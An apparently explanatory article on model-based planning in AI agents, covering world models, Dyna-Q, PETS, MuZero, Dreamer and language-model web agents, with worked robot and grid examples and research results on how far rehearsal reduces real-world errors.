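# Model-based planning in AI agents and how it affects learning from real-world feedback

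## The loop of predicting, acting and learning

In model-based planning, an AI agent chooses actions by predicting their results. The agent has a world model, which is a learned predictor of what follows from an action in a given situation, and it runs candidate actions through this model before taking any of them in the world. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot, or a large language model that operates web pages and code. *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the AI company World Labs, traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality.

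For example, a delivery robot might need to carry a parcel from a loading bay to an office. The shortest route is up an outdoor ramp, which is wet from rain. The robot's world model predicts that the wheels will slip on the ramp, so the robot takes a level corridor instead and arrives three minutes later than it might have. This avoids a possible fall, but it also gives the robot no new information about the ramp. If workers laid a non-slip surface there last week, the prediction was wrong, and it will stay wrong unless the robot learns about the ramp in some other way.

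The first consequence matters a good deal because real trials have practical problems. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a review by groups at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang University and the National University of Singapore, lists the usual ones. Trial and error wears out robots, and a laboratory owns only a few of them. Many mistakes are hard to undo: a robot can hit someone, and an agent on the web can delete a file or send a message. The agent also sees the result of an action only after taking it, when it is too late to choose differently.

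### States, actions, rewards and the hat on the p

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from the results of its actions. The field's main textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an agent and an environment that interact in time steps. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a number, the reward r, and moves to a new state s′. This change of state is called a transition. For the robot, the state includes its position and the condition of the ramp, the actions are the routes, and the reward might be −1 for every minute of travel and −50 for a slip.

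Sutton and Barto count anything the agent can't change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so even the robot's own motors and wheels belong to it. The agent therefore has to find out whether the wheels grip.

The environment's behaviour is a set of probabilities, with the notation

p(s′, r | s, a)

for the probability that state s′ and reward r follow when the agent takes action a in state s. For each pair of s and a these probabilities add up to 1. The notation assumes that the state contains everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. If last night's frost affects the grip, then the frost has to be part of the state.

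Real agents seldom see the whole state. They get observations, such as camera images or sensor readings, and a camera may show that a ramp is shiny but not how much friction it has. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the agent as building an internal state from its past observations and actions, and predicting from that state. Its example is a robot approaching an obstacle hidden from view. If the internal state loses the obstacle's position, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it.

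A policy is a rule that maps a situation to an action, or to a probability for each action. Value is the expected sum of future rewards, usually weighted by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. The value of an action, q(s, a), is the expected sum when the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy.

This example uses invented numbers, which will also be useful further on. The ramp takes two minutes and the corridor five. Without discounting, the corridor has a value of −5 and the ramp has a value of −2 − 50x, where x is the probability of a slip, so the ramp is the better route whenever x is below 0.06.

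The robot doesn't know x. It has an estimate, and a hat over the letter marks the difference: p̂(s′, r | s, a) is the world model, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the environment. The simplest way to get p̂ is to count. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the formula

p̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a)

where n(s, a, s′) is the number of times that s′ followed action a in state s, and n(s, a) is the number of times that the agent took a in s at all. If the robot crossed the wet ramp 40 times in a trial period and slipped 10 times, the estimate is 0.25. The predicted value of the ramp is then −14.5, and the robot takes the corridor. If the true probability on the new surface is 0.02, the true value of the ramp is −3, and the robot gives up two points on every wet day without ever seeing the loss.

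When there are too many states to count, a neural network usually replaces the table. The network can make predictions about ramps the robot has never crossed, based on their similarity to ramps it has crossed. Much of its usefulness and much of its error come from generalizing in this way. World Labs points out that people now also use "world model" for systems that generate video or explorable scenes. Wang and colleagues use the term in the narrower sense that matters for planning, in which the model predicts the consequences of actions and those predictions are used to decide, learn or evaluate.

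### Learning with a model and without one

An agent can learn to act well without any p̂. Model-free learning adjusts the policy, or the values behind it, directly from outcomes. In Q-learning, a common method of this kind, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action and corrects it after each real transition:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracket is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward it got plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state) and its old one. The step size α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects in each update. A robot that learns this way lowers the ramp's Q when it slips there. After enough slips, it goes elsewhere because the ramp's Q is low, without predicting that it would slip.

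Model-based learning fits p̂ to the same transitions and then plans with it. Moerland and colleagues say this gives the agent "reversible access" to the environment's dynamics. In the model, the robot can return to the loading bay and try another route any number of times, whereas in the real world it has to continue from wherever its last action left it, even if that is at the foot of the ramp with a dented parcel.

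Sutton and Barto say that methods that use a model often make fuller use of limited experience and reach a better policy with fewer real interactions, but that model-free methods are simpler and unaffected by biases in the design of a model. They also think that people have exaggerated the contrast, and Dyna, an architecture they describe at length, supports that view. A Dyna agent applies the same learning rule to real transitions and to transitions generated by its model, so the two kinds of update differ only in where the experience came from.

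The second consequence in the ramp story, the missing information, also affects a model-free robot, which avoids the ramp once slipping on it has lowered its Q-value. A planner can avoid a ramp it has never tried, because its model generalizes from other ramps and may confidently predict a slip.

### The five steps

An agent that learns a model and plans with it goes round a loop:

1. Predict. Starting from its estimate of the current state, the agent gives the world model a candidate action and gets back a predicted next state and reward. It can feed the predicted state in again with a further action, and a chain of such predictions is a rollout.
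2. Plan. The planner, the part of the agent that compares rollouts, selects an action. Planners differ greatly in how they search, but all of them rank actions by predicted results. Steps 1 and 2 together are rehearsal, and the agent may repeat them thousands of times before it moves.
3. Act. The agent takes the selected action in the environment.
4. Observe. The environment returns an observation and a reward. The difference between these and the prediction is the prediction error.
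5. Update. The agent adds the transition to its replay buffer, the store of past real transitions, and refits the world model to the contents. It may update its policy and values as well.

Real feedback consists of observations, rewards or penalties that come from the environment and not from the model. The agent receives it in step 4 and uses it in step 5. Step 3 determines which feedback the agent will get. Steps 1 and 2 use only the observation that sets the starting point. If a robot rehearses the wet ramp a thousand times with p̂ at 0.25, it will get about 250 simulated slips. These all derive from the ten slips already in the buffer, so they add no evidence about the ramp. Rehearsal can improve the policy as far as p̂ allows, but it can't bring p̂ closer to p.

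In step 5, the agent may update both its world model and its policy. The world model needs real transitions, but the policy can learn from either real transitions or the model's rollouts. Wang and colleagues treat learning from rollouts as a separate way of using a model. A policy trained on rollouts may never use the model once deployed, but its weights can still carry the model's biases, which deleting the model would not remove.

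### Evidence not collected, and evidence not used

A false prediction can survive this loop in two ways, and they call for different repairs.

In one case, the agent never gets the real feedback that would contradict its prediction, because it never takes the action that would produce it, as with the robot in the corridor. Sutton and Barto show this in a small maze. At first, the only way from start to goal leads around the left end of a barrier. After 3,000 steps, a shorter way opens at the right end, and the old one stays open. A standard Dyna agent never switched to the shorter way. Its model showed no gap on the right, so more planning only made it less likely to go and look. The agent occasionally took random actions, but it would have needed many in a row to find the gap. In a companion maze, the old way closed when the new one opened. There the agents ran into the barrier, received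 no reward for a while, and then found the new route, because following the mistaken plan exposed them to evidence against it.

In the other, the evidence arrives but the model hardly changes. Suppose a technician drives the robot over the resurfaced ramp 20 times in the rain without a slip. The buffer now holds 10 slips in 60 crossings, and the estimate falls from 0.25 to about 0.17. This is still far above 0.06, so the robot keeps taking the corridor. Its choice would change only after 127 clean crossings in a row, counting these 20. The arithmetic is correct, but the update treats crossings of the old and new surfaces as if they were the same, and the old ones outnumber the new. Moerland and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a small neural network. They drew 150 data points from one curve, changed the curve, drew 50 more, and fitted the network to all 200 as if nothing had changed.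 The network had trouble following the new curve because it was still being fitted to the old points.

An engineer can tell the two cases apart by looking in the replay buffer. If it holds no recent crossings of the ramp, the robot needs to take a different action or get its information from someone else, because a better update rule would have no new data to use. If it holds recent crossings but the prediction hasn't changed, the fault is in the update, and more driving would correct the prediction only slowly. The two problems also make each other worse. After the technician's 20 crossings the estimate is still too high, so the robot avoids the ramp and records no further crossings.

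### Not knowing, and chance

Whether the robot should try the ramp depends on what kind of uncertainty it has. If a coin has landed heads in about half of a thousand flips, the right prediction for the next flip is a 50% chance of heads. The prediction is the same for an unflipped coin from a workshop that makes only two-headed and two-tailed coins, in equal numbers. The uncertainty about the first coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from randomness, and more flips won't reduce it. The uncertainty about the second is epistemic, which means that it comes from a lack of knowledge, and one flip removes it. A planner that uses only the 50% figure can't distinguish the coin worth flipping from the other one.

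The ramp involves both kinds of uncertainty. Even a robot that knew the slip probability was 0.02 couldn't know whether it would slip today. Uncertainty about whether the probability is 0.02 or 0.25 comes from ignorance. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, observes that the boundary between them depends on what the agent measures, because extra measurements can reduce what looked like randomness. For example, slips that seem random may turn out to depend on the depth of the water once the robot has a sensor for it.

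An agent that chooses its own data can gather more of it without reducing its epistemic uncertainty, although textbook definitions usually say that more data reduces it. Young (2026) proves this in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* with an example much like the two coins. All the training data come from a region where every outcome is a fair coin flip, and the question is about another region, where a single hidden bit determines the outcome. Uncertainty about the second region stays at exactly one bit however much data the agent collects from the first, but one observation from the second region reduces it to zero. The corridor and the ramp are related in roughly the same way, so ten thousand trips along the corridor will make the robot very good at predicting corridors but do little to reduce its uncertainty about the ramp.

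Young also works out that the uncertainty falls when a small share of the data does come from the region in question, but the number of observations needed is inversely proportional to that share. A robot that tries the ramp on one wet trip in a thousand would probably need about a thousand wet trips before it learned much.

Agents also have to estimate how much they don't know. A common method is to train several networks and measure how much their predictions disagree, but Young's results cast doubt on this method too. Under one kind of training, the disagreement goes to zero while the real uncertainty doesn't change. Under another, the disagreement reflects the networks' random starting weights, and a training setting determines its size. If several networks agree about the ramp, their agreement may come only from how they were trained.

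## How an agent tries out actions in a learned model

Agents use a learned model in three main ways. Some search it for a good action before each move. Others train a policy in advance on model-generated experience, then act from the policy alone. Many language-model agents write down an action's likely effects and read that prediction before acting. All three methods let agents try out actions before taking them, but at different times, which affects how soon a real outcome can change the agent's behaviour.

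### A grid with a pit

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of four squares. It starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right. The two squares between them are a pit, and the top row is solid floor. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It loses 1 point for each move and gains 10 for reaching the goal. If it moves into the pit, it loses 100 points and the attempt ends.

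This robot has never fallen, but its world model predicts all of these results correctly. The planner adds up the predicted rewards of each plan, and the total is the plan's predicted return:

| Plan | What the model predicts | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, right | The robot falls on the first move | −100 |
| up, right, right, right, down | The robot reaches the goal on the fifth move | −5 + 10 = 5 |

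The planner selects the second plan and the robot moves up, having fallen only in the model. With four possible moves at each of five steps, there are 1,024 plans, so a computer could easily check them all. The 256 plans that begin with "right" all score −100, and only one plan reaches the goal.

This robot has never fallen, so its model must have generalized from falls at other edges, perhaps by other robots or in a simulator. Rehearsal lets this robot avoid the fall only because the training data contain similar falls. A network trained without examples of any kind of drop might predict that the robot would roll straight across, for a return of −3 + 10 = 7, and the planner would choose that plan over the safe one.

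### Planning before every move

Most robots have too many possible plans to check them all, because a motor command can usually take any value within a range and a plan may contain hundreds of commands. Engineers often handle this with model-predictive control, in which the agent plans several steps ahead, takes only the first action, observes the result, and plans again from there.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, combine this with a search procedure called the cross-entropy method. Their algorithm, PETS, works as follows:

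1. Act at random for one trial and train the world model on the results.
2. From the current state, draw many action sequences from a probability distribution.
3. Roll out each sequence in the model and add up its rewards.
4. Keep the best few sequences and refit the distribution to them, so that the next draw produces more like them.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.
6. Take the first action of the best sequence and discard the rest.
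7. Record what happened and return to step 2 from the new state.
8. When the trial ends, retrain the model on all the data and begin another trial.

The distribution in step 2 covers every command at every future time step. A robot with six motors and a plan of 30 time steps needs a distribution over 180 numbers. *UDUC* (2024), a paper on robust control, starts each number with a mean of zero and a variance of one. On the grid, the planner would keep a probability for each move at each of the five time steps. About a quarter of the first batch would begin with "right" and score −100. Few or none of these would remain after step 4, so fewer sequences in the next batch would begin with "right". Chua and colleagues found that their agents learned faster with this method than with purely random sequences.

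PETS also allows for uncertainty in the predictions. It trains five networks on different random samples of the data. For each candidate plan, it makes 20 copies of the current state, moves each copy forward with one of the networks, and averages the returns. Suppose 19 copies follow the top row to the goal and one slips into the pit on its second move. That copy's return of −101 lowers the plan's average from 5 to −0.3. A planner that followed only the most likely outcome would still score the plan 5.

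This loop uses real feedback in two ways. First, the planner starts from the newly observed state at every step. If the wheels spin and the robot is still on the start square, the planner plans from there, and the model doesn't have to change. Second, the outcome becomes training data, but PETS retrains its networks only once per trial. If the motor that moves the robot up has failed, the model will keep predicting that "up" works, and the robot may keep trying it until the trial ends.

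The length of the plan also matters. No three-move plan reaches the goal, and every one that avoids the pit scores −3, so the planner rates going up no higher than driving into a wall. Longer plans need more computation, and prediction errors build up over more steps. A common remedy is to stop the rollout early and add the estimated value of the state it has reached.

### Searching a tree in a learned model

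*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind built from three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and predicts its value and a probability for each action. These probabilities, called the policy prior, are a first guess at what to do before any search.

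The search builds a tree with the current situation at its root and a branch for each action. It repeats three stages, and each repetition is one simulation:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the search follows the branch with the highest score until it reaches a branch that it hasn't explored.
2. Expansion. The model predicts the reward and the hidden state at the end of that branch, and then the value and policy prior of the new state.
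3. Backup. The search adds the predicted rewards along the path to the new state's value, and uses the sum to update the average for every action on the path.

The score in the selection stage is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where Q is the action's average result so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P is the policy prior, N(s) is the number of times the search has chosen an action at this point in the tree, and N(s, a) is the number of times it chose this one. The factor c is about 1.25 unless the tree is very large. The score is high for actions that have done well, and also for actions that the prior favours and the search has rarely tried.

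On the grid, suppose the search has left the start square nine times, eight times by "up" and once by "right". "Up" has an average result of 0.9 and a prior of 0.6, while "right" has an average result of 0 and a prior of 0.38. "Up" then scores 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 and "right" scores 0.71, so the search goes up again. A third action, with a prior of 0.01 and no visits, scores 0.04, so the search would probably not try it for a long time.

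MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. It then picks a move at random, with higher probability for the moves the search visited more often. As in PETS, each real move gives the search a new starting point. To train its networks, MuZero takes a stretch of real play from the replay buffer and feeds its actions to the model for five steps. It then adjusts the networks so that their predictions match the rewards that followed, a value estimate based on later rewards, and the choices the search made. The copy of the network that plays the games gets the new weights every 1,000 training steps.

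An agent can also learn the search procedure. In *Thinker* (2023), Chung, Anokhin and Krueger typically gave their agent 19 imagined steps in the model before each real step. At each imagined step, the agent chooses an action to try and decides whether to return to the current real state and start another rollout. It receives rewards only for real steps, so real outcomes also train how it plans.

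### Learning from imagined experience

All these planners have to compute before each move. An agent can instead do its rehearsal in advance and store the results in a policy or a table of values. Dyna-Q, a simple form of Sutton's Dyna architecture, shows how. It combines the Q-learning rule with a table, Model(s, a), that holds the last observed result of each action. It repeats six lines:

1. Observe the current state s.
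2. Choose an action a, usually the one with the highest Q(s, a) and occasionally a random one.
3. Take the action and observe the reward r and the next state s′.
4. Update Q(s, a) with the Q-learning rule.
5. Store r and s′ in Model(s, a).
6. Repeat n times: pick at random a state that the agent has visited and an action that it took there, look up the stored result, and apply the update from line 4 to it.

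Suppose the robot wanders along the top row and reaches the goal for the first time, with a step size of 1 and no discounting. Line 4 changes the value of the last move, from the top right square down to the goal, to −1 + 10 = 9. The values of the earlier moves don't yet reflect the goal. Without line 6, each further trip along the same route would carry the information back by only one square, so it would take four more trips to reach the start. With line 6, the robot can do this while standing still. Simulated updates give the move before last a value of 8, and the moves before that 7, 6 and finally 5 for "up" at the start square, which is the return that the planner predicted. Because line 6 picks its states at random, it will usually need more than four updates, but these use only computer time.

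Dyna-Q can't predict the robot's first fall, because the table contains only moves that the robot has made. The robot may avoid the pit because "up" already has a higher value, but a random choice in line 2 can still send it over the edge. After one real fall, line 6 can replay it any number of times. Feedback from each real step changes both tables, and the n simulated updates between real steps use only stored results.

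Dreamer applies the same idea to camera images and game screens, where a table is impossible. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) points out that Dreamer, unlike Dyna, computes its policy only from simulated experience. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

The agent's world model compresses each image into a small set of variables, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of past variables and actions. Together, the variables and the memory form the latent state. The model also predicts the next variables from the memory alone, before the next image arrives. Training brings this prediction and the compressed image closer together. Once the predictions are good enough, the model can continue without images by using each prediction as the next input. It also predicts the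 reward and whether the episode will continue.

Two more networks learn from these rollouts: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates value. Each rollout starts from a real situation in the replay buffer. The actor chooses an action, the model predicts the next latent state, and the two alternate for up to 16 steps. Training then makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than the critic estimated, and less likely if the return was worse. As *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) points out, the policy learns from sequences of latent states, not pixels.

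Sixteen steps is a short time in most of these tasks. With Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997 and a steady reward, the first 16 steps make up less than 5% of the discounted total, and the critic has to estimate the rest. The critic also learns mainly from imagined rollouts, although Hafner and colleagues add a smaller training term based on rewards from the replay buffer, because some rewards are hard for the model to predict.

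In the environment, the trained actor chooses each action without looking ahead. It receives each new observation, so it can react if an obstacle appears. But an unexpected outcome changes the actor's weights only after the outcome enters the buffer, the world model trains on it, and the actor trains on new rollouts. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) describes this process as cycles of imagination and execution. In DreamerV3, training runs alongside the interaction, so the delay may be short. If engineers turn training off when they deploy the agent, the outcome never changes the actor's weights.

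### Predicting the next page in words

A language-model agent can try out actions in text before taking them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes such an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, calls the tools and passes the results back to the model. A world model for this kind of agent might take a web page and a proposed click and predict what the page will show next.

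In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could already predict what an action would do to a web page. They gave several models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a page, an action and two possible next pages. The models picked the right page only 54.75% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. But GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the right action out of ten rose from 53% to 73% when it could also read the result of each action. These models had trouble predicting results but could use them, which is a good reason to add a separate world model. Current models may well predict results better.

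To train a world model for web browsing, Chae and colleagues let an agent browse and recorded each page, the action, and the page that followed. Pages averaged about 4,000 tokens, and most of a page stayed the same after a click. So they used a program to match the elements of the two pages and list what the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned the list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict.

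At each step, the finished agent draws several candidate actions from its policy, and the world model describes the likely result of each. Another language model scores the results against the user's goal, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. For example, if the world model predicts that clicking "buy" will lead to a charge for a non-refundable ticket, the agent could choose a different action. This method predicts only one step ahead.

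*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks further ahead when that seems worthwhile. The agent first decides how many steps to imagine, which can be none. The policy then proposes an action, the world model predicts the next state in text, and the two alternate for the chosen number of steps. The agent reviews the imagined sequence for progress and conflicts before choosing a real action, which may differ from the first one it imagined. Liu and colleagues vary the number of steps because a short sequence can miss a later consequence, while a long one can amplify the model's errors.

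In one version of their system, no weights change and the agent chooses the length by reasoning about the task. In the other, a small added layer learns to choose it. Liu and colleagues first train this layer on expert demonstrations. For each expert action, they look for the length of rollout that makes the action most probable, minus a penalty for every imagined step. Reinforcement learning then trains the layer and the policy together on

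reward − λ₁ × (number of imagined steps) − λ₂

where λ₁ is the price of an imagined step and λ₂ is a fixed charge for each real step. The world model's weights stay fixed during this stage. Real outcomes can therefore teach the policy when to look ahead, but they don't correct the predictions that it sees.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, put everything into one language model. Before acting, it writes a short forecast and a probability q that it will succeed. Training it on examples in this format didn't work by itself, because it learned to write plausible forecasts that had little to do with what happened. They therefore started earlier, with a large set of recorded tasks into which they had inserted summaries of what came next. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewards forecasts whose keywords turn up in the later steps, and scores the probability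 with

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that failed after giving itself a 90% chance gets −0.81, and one that gave itself 30% gets −0.09.

Outside training, real feedback usually reaches these agents only through the context, the text that the language model reads before it responds. The harness adds the new page or tool result to the context, and the weights stay the same. The world models of Chae et al. and Liu et al. receive only the current state and the proposed action (plus the user's instruction, in the web agent), with no record of their earlier predictions. If such a model wrongly predicts that a button will save a draft, it will probably make the same mistake when the agent returns to that page. The model of Zhang et al. receives the whole history of the task, so a failed prediction can inform later ones. That correction is lost when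 the task ends, unless the harness saves a note of it.

### What the model predicts, and what it can leave out

These models differ in how much of the world they have to predict. People can inspect the output of a model that predicts every pixel of the next image, but Schrittwieser and colleagues argue that planning in pixels takes too much computation in large problems and that most of the model's capacity may go into irrelevant detail. Dreamer plans in a latent state, but during training it must also reconstruct the image from that state. *MuDreamer* (2024) presents a version without this requirement and explains that the purpose of reconstruction is to make all the information in the observation pass through the latent state.

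MuZero has no such requirement. Its training compares only rewards, values and policies with their targets, so the hidden state can be anything that helps to predict them. The theory behind this is value equivalence, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines with the one-step update of a value function v under a policy π. When each action has one definite result, the update for state s is

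Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

where the sum runs over all actions and s′ is the state that follows action a. A model is value-equivalent to the environment if both give the same result in every state, for every policy and value function in some chosen set.

Which models count as value-equivalent depends greatly on the choice of policies. Suppose the set contains only the robot's current policy, which always goes up from the start square. The probability of "right" is then zero, so the term for "right" disappears from the sum. A model could predict that moving right leads into the pit or straight to the goal and be value-equivalent in either case, because both versions correctly give the current policy a return of 5. But a planner that evaluated "right" would get −100 from the first version and 9 from the second.

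*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes how MuZero's model learns from sequences that its own policy produced. Early in training, these will include many bad moves, but the replay buffer keeps only recent play, so examples of falling into the pit eventually drop out as the policy improves. A model that predicts images would also lack recent examples of falling, but it would still have to represent the edge of the pit whenever the edge was in view, which might help it generalize. A model that predicts only reward and value has less need to represent the edge if the policy never goes near it.

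Jinke He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's learned model can evaluate policies, using agents they had trained on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the actual rewards. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and its errors grew as the policy differed more from the one that had collected the data. Schrittwieser and colleagues had more encouraging results in Go, where MuZero's learned model did as well as a perfect simulator even in searches about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, longer searches helped only up to about 100 simulations, which they suggest may be because the model was less accurate.

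MuZero still plays well partly because of the policy prior. He and colleagues found that the prior steers the search towards actions for which the model is more accurate. In the grid example, the action with a prior of 0.01 scored only 0.04 for this reason. The prior protects the agent from bad predictions about unfamiliar actions, but it also limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. For example, if someone laid a plank across the pit, the search would rarely consider moving right.

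## How many real errors rehearsal saves

Saving errors could mean that an agent needs fewer real interactions to learn a task, causes fewer harmful events, or succeeds at more of its tasks. An agent can improve on one of these measures without improving on the others. Suppose the delivery robot needs 100 practice trips to learn its routes and falls on 10 of them. With a world model, it might need only 50 trips but still fall 10 times. If it then delivers 95 parcels in 100, up from 80, that figure doesn't include the falls during practice. Researchers most often report task success and seldom count harm.

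### Less practice for physical robots

In 2022, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues ran Dreamer on physical robots in a project called DayDreamer. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator. It still made its mistakes on a real floor, but a laboratory can allow an hour of them.

*WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much real practice a world model saves a robot arm. The arm had five tasks, such as pressing a toaster button, fitting a block into a hole, and moving a ring from one pillar to another. For each task, it started from 20 human demonstrations and then practised, while a person corrected it when necessary. The comparison method, HIL-SERL, learned only from the demonstrations and this real practice. *WorldSample* added a world model that takes a stretch of real practice, changes the arm's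 movements slightly, and predicts the video the cameras would have recorded. A second model labels each predicted attempt as a success or a failure. The policy then trains on a mix of real and predicted attempts, at most 30% of them predicted.

Average success rose from 56% to 82%, and average training time fell from 83 minutes to 64. Xue and colleagues treat this 23% fall in training time as the reduction in physical interaction. Training time fell from 60 minutes to 30 for block fitting, but only from 110 to 100 for picking up an object and placing it in a container.

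These savings depended on careful use of the predictions. In the block-fitting task, Xue and colleagues removed their rules about which predicted attempts to use and how many. The robot still ended with a higher success rate than HIL-SERL (86% against 63%), but training took 69 minutes, longer than the 60 minutes it took without a world model. When they removed only the rule that holds back predicted data while the policy is uncertain, people had to correct the robot for 43% of the time, compared with 27% without a world model.

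Some robots do all their task practice in the model. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a robot arm whose world model learned from six hours of play, in which people moved the arm around by remote control. The arm's policy had already learned seven tasks from 100 demonstrations each. Further training inside the world model then raised success by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points on three tasks where the original policy had succeeded 50 to 55% of the time. During this stage, the arm moved only for the tests. Each test had 20 episodes, so the 20-point gain is four episodes and could easily be luck. The 40-point gain is eight episodes, which is less likely to be luck.

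The recordings used to train a world model are also real interactions, and some contain real errors. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model from Meta that learned first from over a million hours of internet video and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm operated by remote control. The robot recordings include failures as well as successes. The researchers then used the model to control arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings. They used model-predictive control to find actions whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal. In three reaching tests, the arm came within 4 cm of the target without any practice in the new laboratory.

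A model can need very little real data when it has learned most of what it needs elsewhere. *World Action Planner* (2026) describes a world model that trained on simulated data and then adapted to a real robot using 10 recorded attempts, all of them failures. It could then predict what successfully placing a can would look like. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap's Dreamer 4 (2025) instead learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recordings alone, without playing the game during training. In both cases, people or other programs had already made many of the mistakes that the model learned from.

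Many other robot experiments report only success rates, and what those rates show depends on which systems are compared. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy that had learned from 40 to 200 demonstrations per task succeeded 43.4% of the time across four tasks, and 75.1% after reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model. Because this compares the same policy before and after the extra training, it is good evidence that the training helped, but not that it was better than the same amount of practice on the real robot. *GlanceWAM* (2026) reports 79.2% success for a policy that predicts future images while it acts, against 69.6% for π0.5, a policy pretrained on a large collection of robot data, with 50 trials per task. The two systems also differ in training data and design, so the ten-point difference can't all be credited to looking ahead.

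*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison because it changes only the world model. Two versions of a robot's policy had the same starting point, the same amount of real interaction and the same number of rollouts, but trained in different world models. On four real tasks, the version trained in the model designed to follow actions more faithfully had a success rate 12 to 24 percentage points higher, or three to six more successes in 25 trials. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports that training in a learned model also led to higher real-robot success than training in a hand-programmed simulator on three of four tasks.

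### Fewer collisions

An agent can reduce harm directly by predicting it separately from reward. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends Dreamer this way. Each time step has a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 when the robot touches a hazard. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its expected total cost below a set limit. A limit close to zero allows almost no collisions.

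One version of SafeDreamer plans before every move with the same kind of search as PETS, but it also estimates the total cost of each action sequence and uses that estimate to decide which sequences to keep. If enough sequences have an estimated cost below b, it keeps the ones with the most reward among them. If too few do, it keeps the sequences with the lowest estimated cost, whatever their reward.

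Suppose the cost limit is 1. One plan has a predicted reward of 8 and a predicted cost of 2, while another has a predicted reward of 5 and no predicted cost. If there are enough safe plans, the agent drops the first plan, however high its predicted reward.

In another version, the agent ranks the safe plans by predicted reward minus λ times predicted cost, and adjusts the weight λ according to the costs of its real episodes. If the robot keeps hitting things that its model failed to predict, λ can rise and quickly make it more cautious, before the model has improved. But a higher λ has no effect on a collision whose predicted cost is zero.

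Huang and colleagues report nearly zero safety violations on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and better results than model-free and earlier model-based methods. They say that when the limit on violations is close to zero, many model-free methods either exceed it or stay within it by failing to do the task. They attribute this partly to inaccurate estimates of long-term violations.

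These are good results for a trained agent, but they come from a simulator, where collisions do no real damage. SafeDreamer's cost predictor learns from the agent's own past experience, so the agent must have some collisions before it can predict them. Measurements taken after training leave these collisions out. A physical robot's total harm includes the harm done during training, and a robot that works for only a short time may never avoid enough collisions to make up for those it had while learning.

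Xue and colleagues measured the share of the time that a person had to step in to correct a physical robot, which is close to a count of its errors. In the block-fitting task, their full method raised success from 63% to 95%, but human corrections during practice fell only from 27% to 24% of the time. However, the robot practised for half as long, so the total amount of correction probably fell by about half.

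### Practice on simulated websites and tools

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether plans that language-model agents make in a text world model still work in the environment it imitates. The world models were small language models trained to predict what an environment would return after each action. The environments included ALFWorld, a household described in text; SciWorld, which involves science experiments; TextWorld, a text adventure game; and WebShop, a test version of a shopping site.

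Li and colleagues let agents carry out whole tasks inside the model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. (For these tests, the "real" environment is the original program.) They calculated a consistency ratio:

success rate of the replayed actions / success rate when the agent acts directly in the environment

The ratio divides an agent's success rate with actions chosen inside the model by its success rate when acting directly, so a ratio of 1 means that the agent lost nothing by working from predictions. With the better-documented of the two models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. Shopping is harder to predict than a household with a few rules because a search on a shopping site can return almost anything. An agent using GPT-4o completed 29% of its shopping tasks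 when it acted directly and 17% with actions it had chosen inside the model, a ratio of 0.56.

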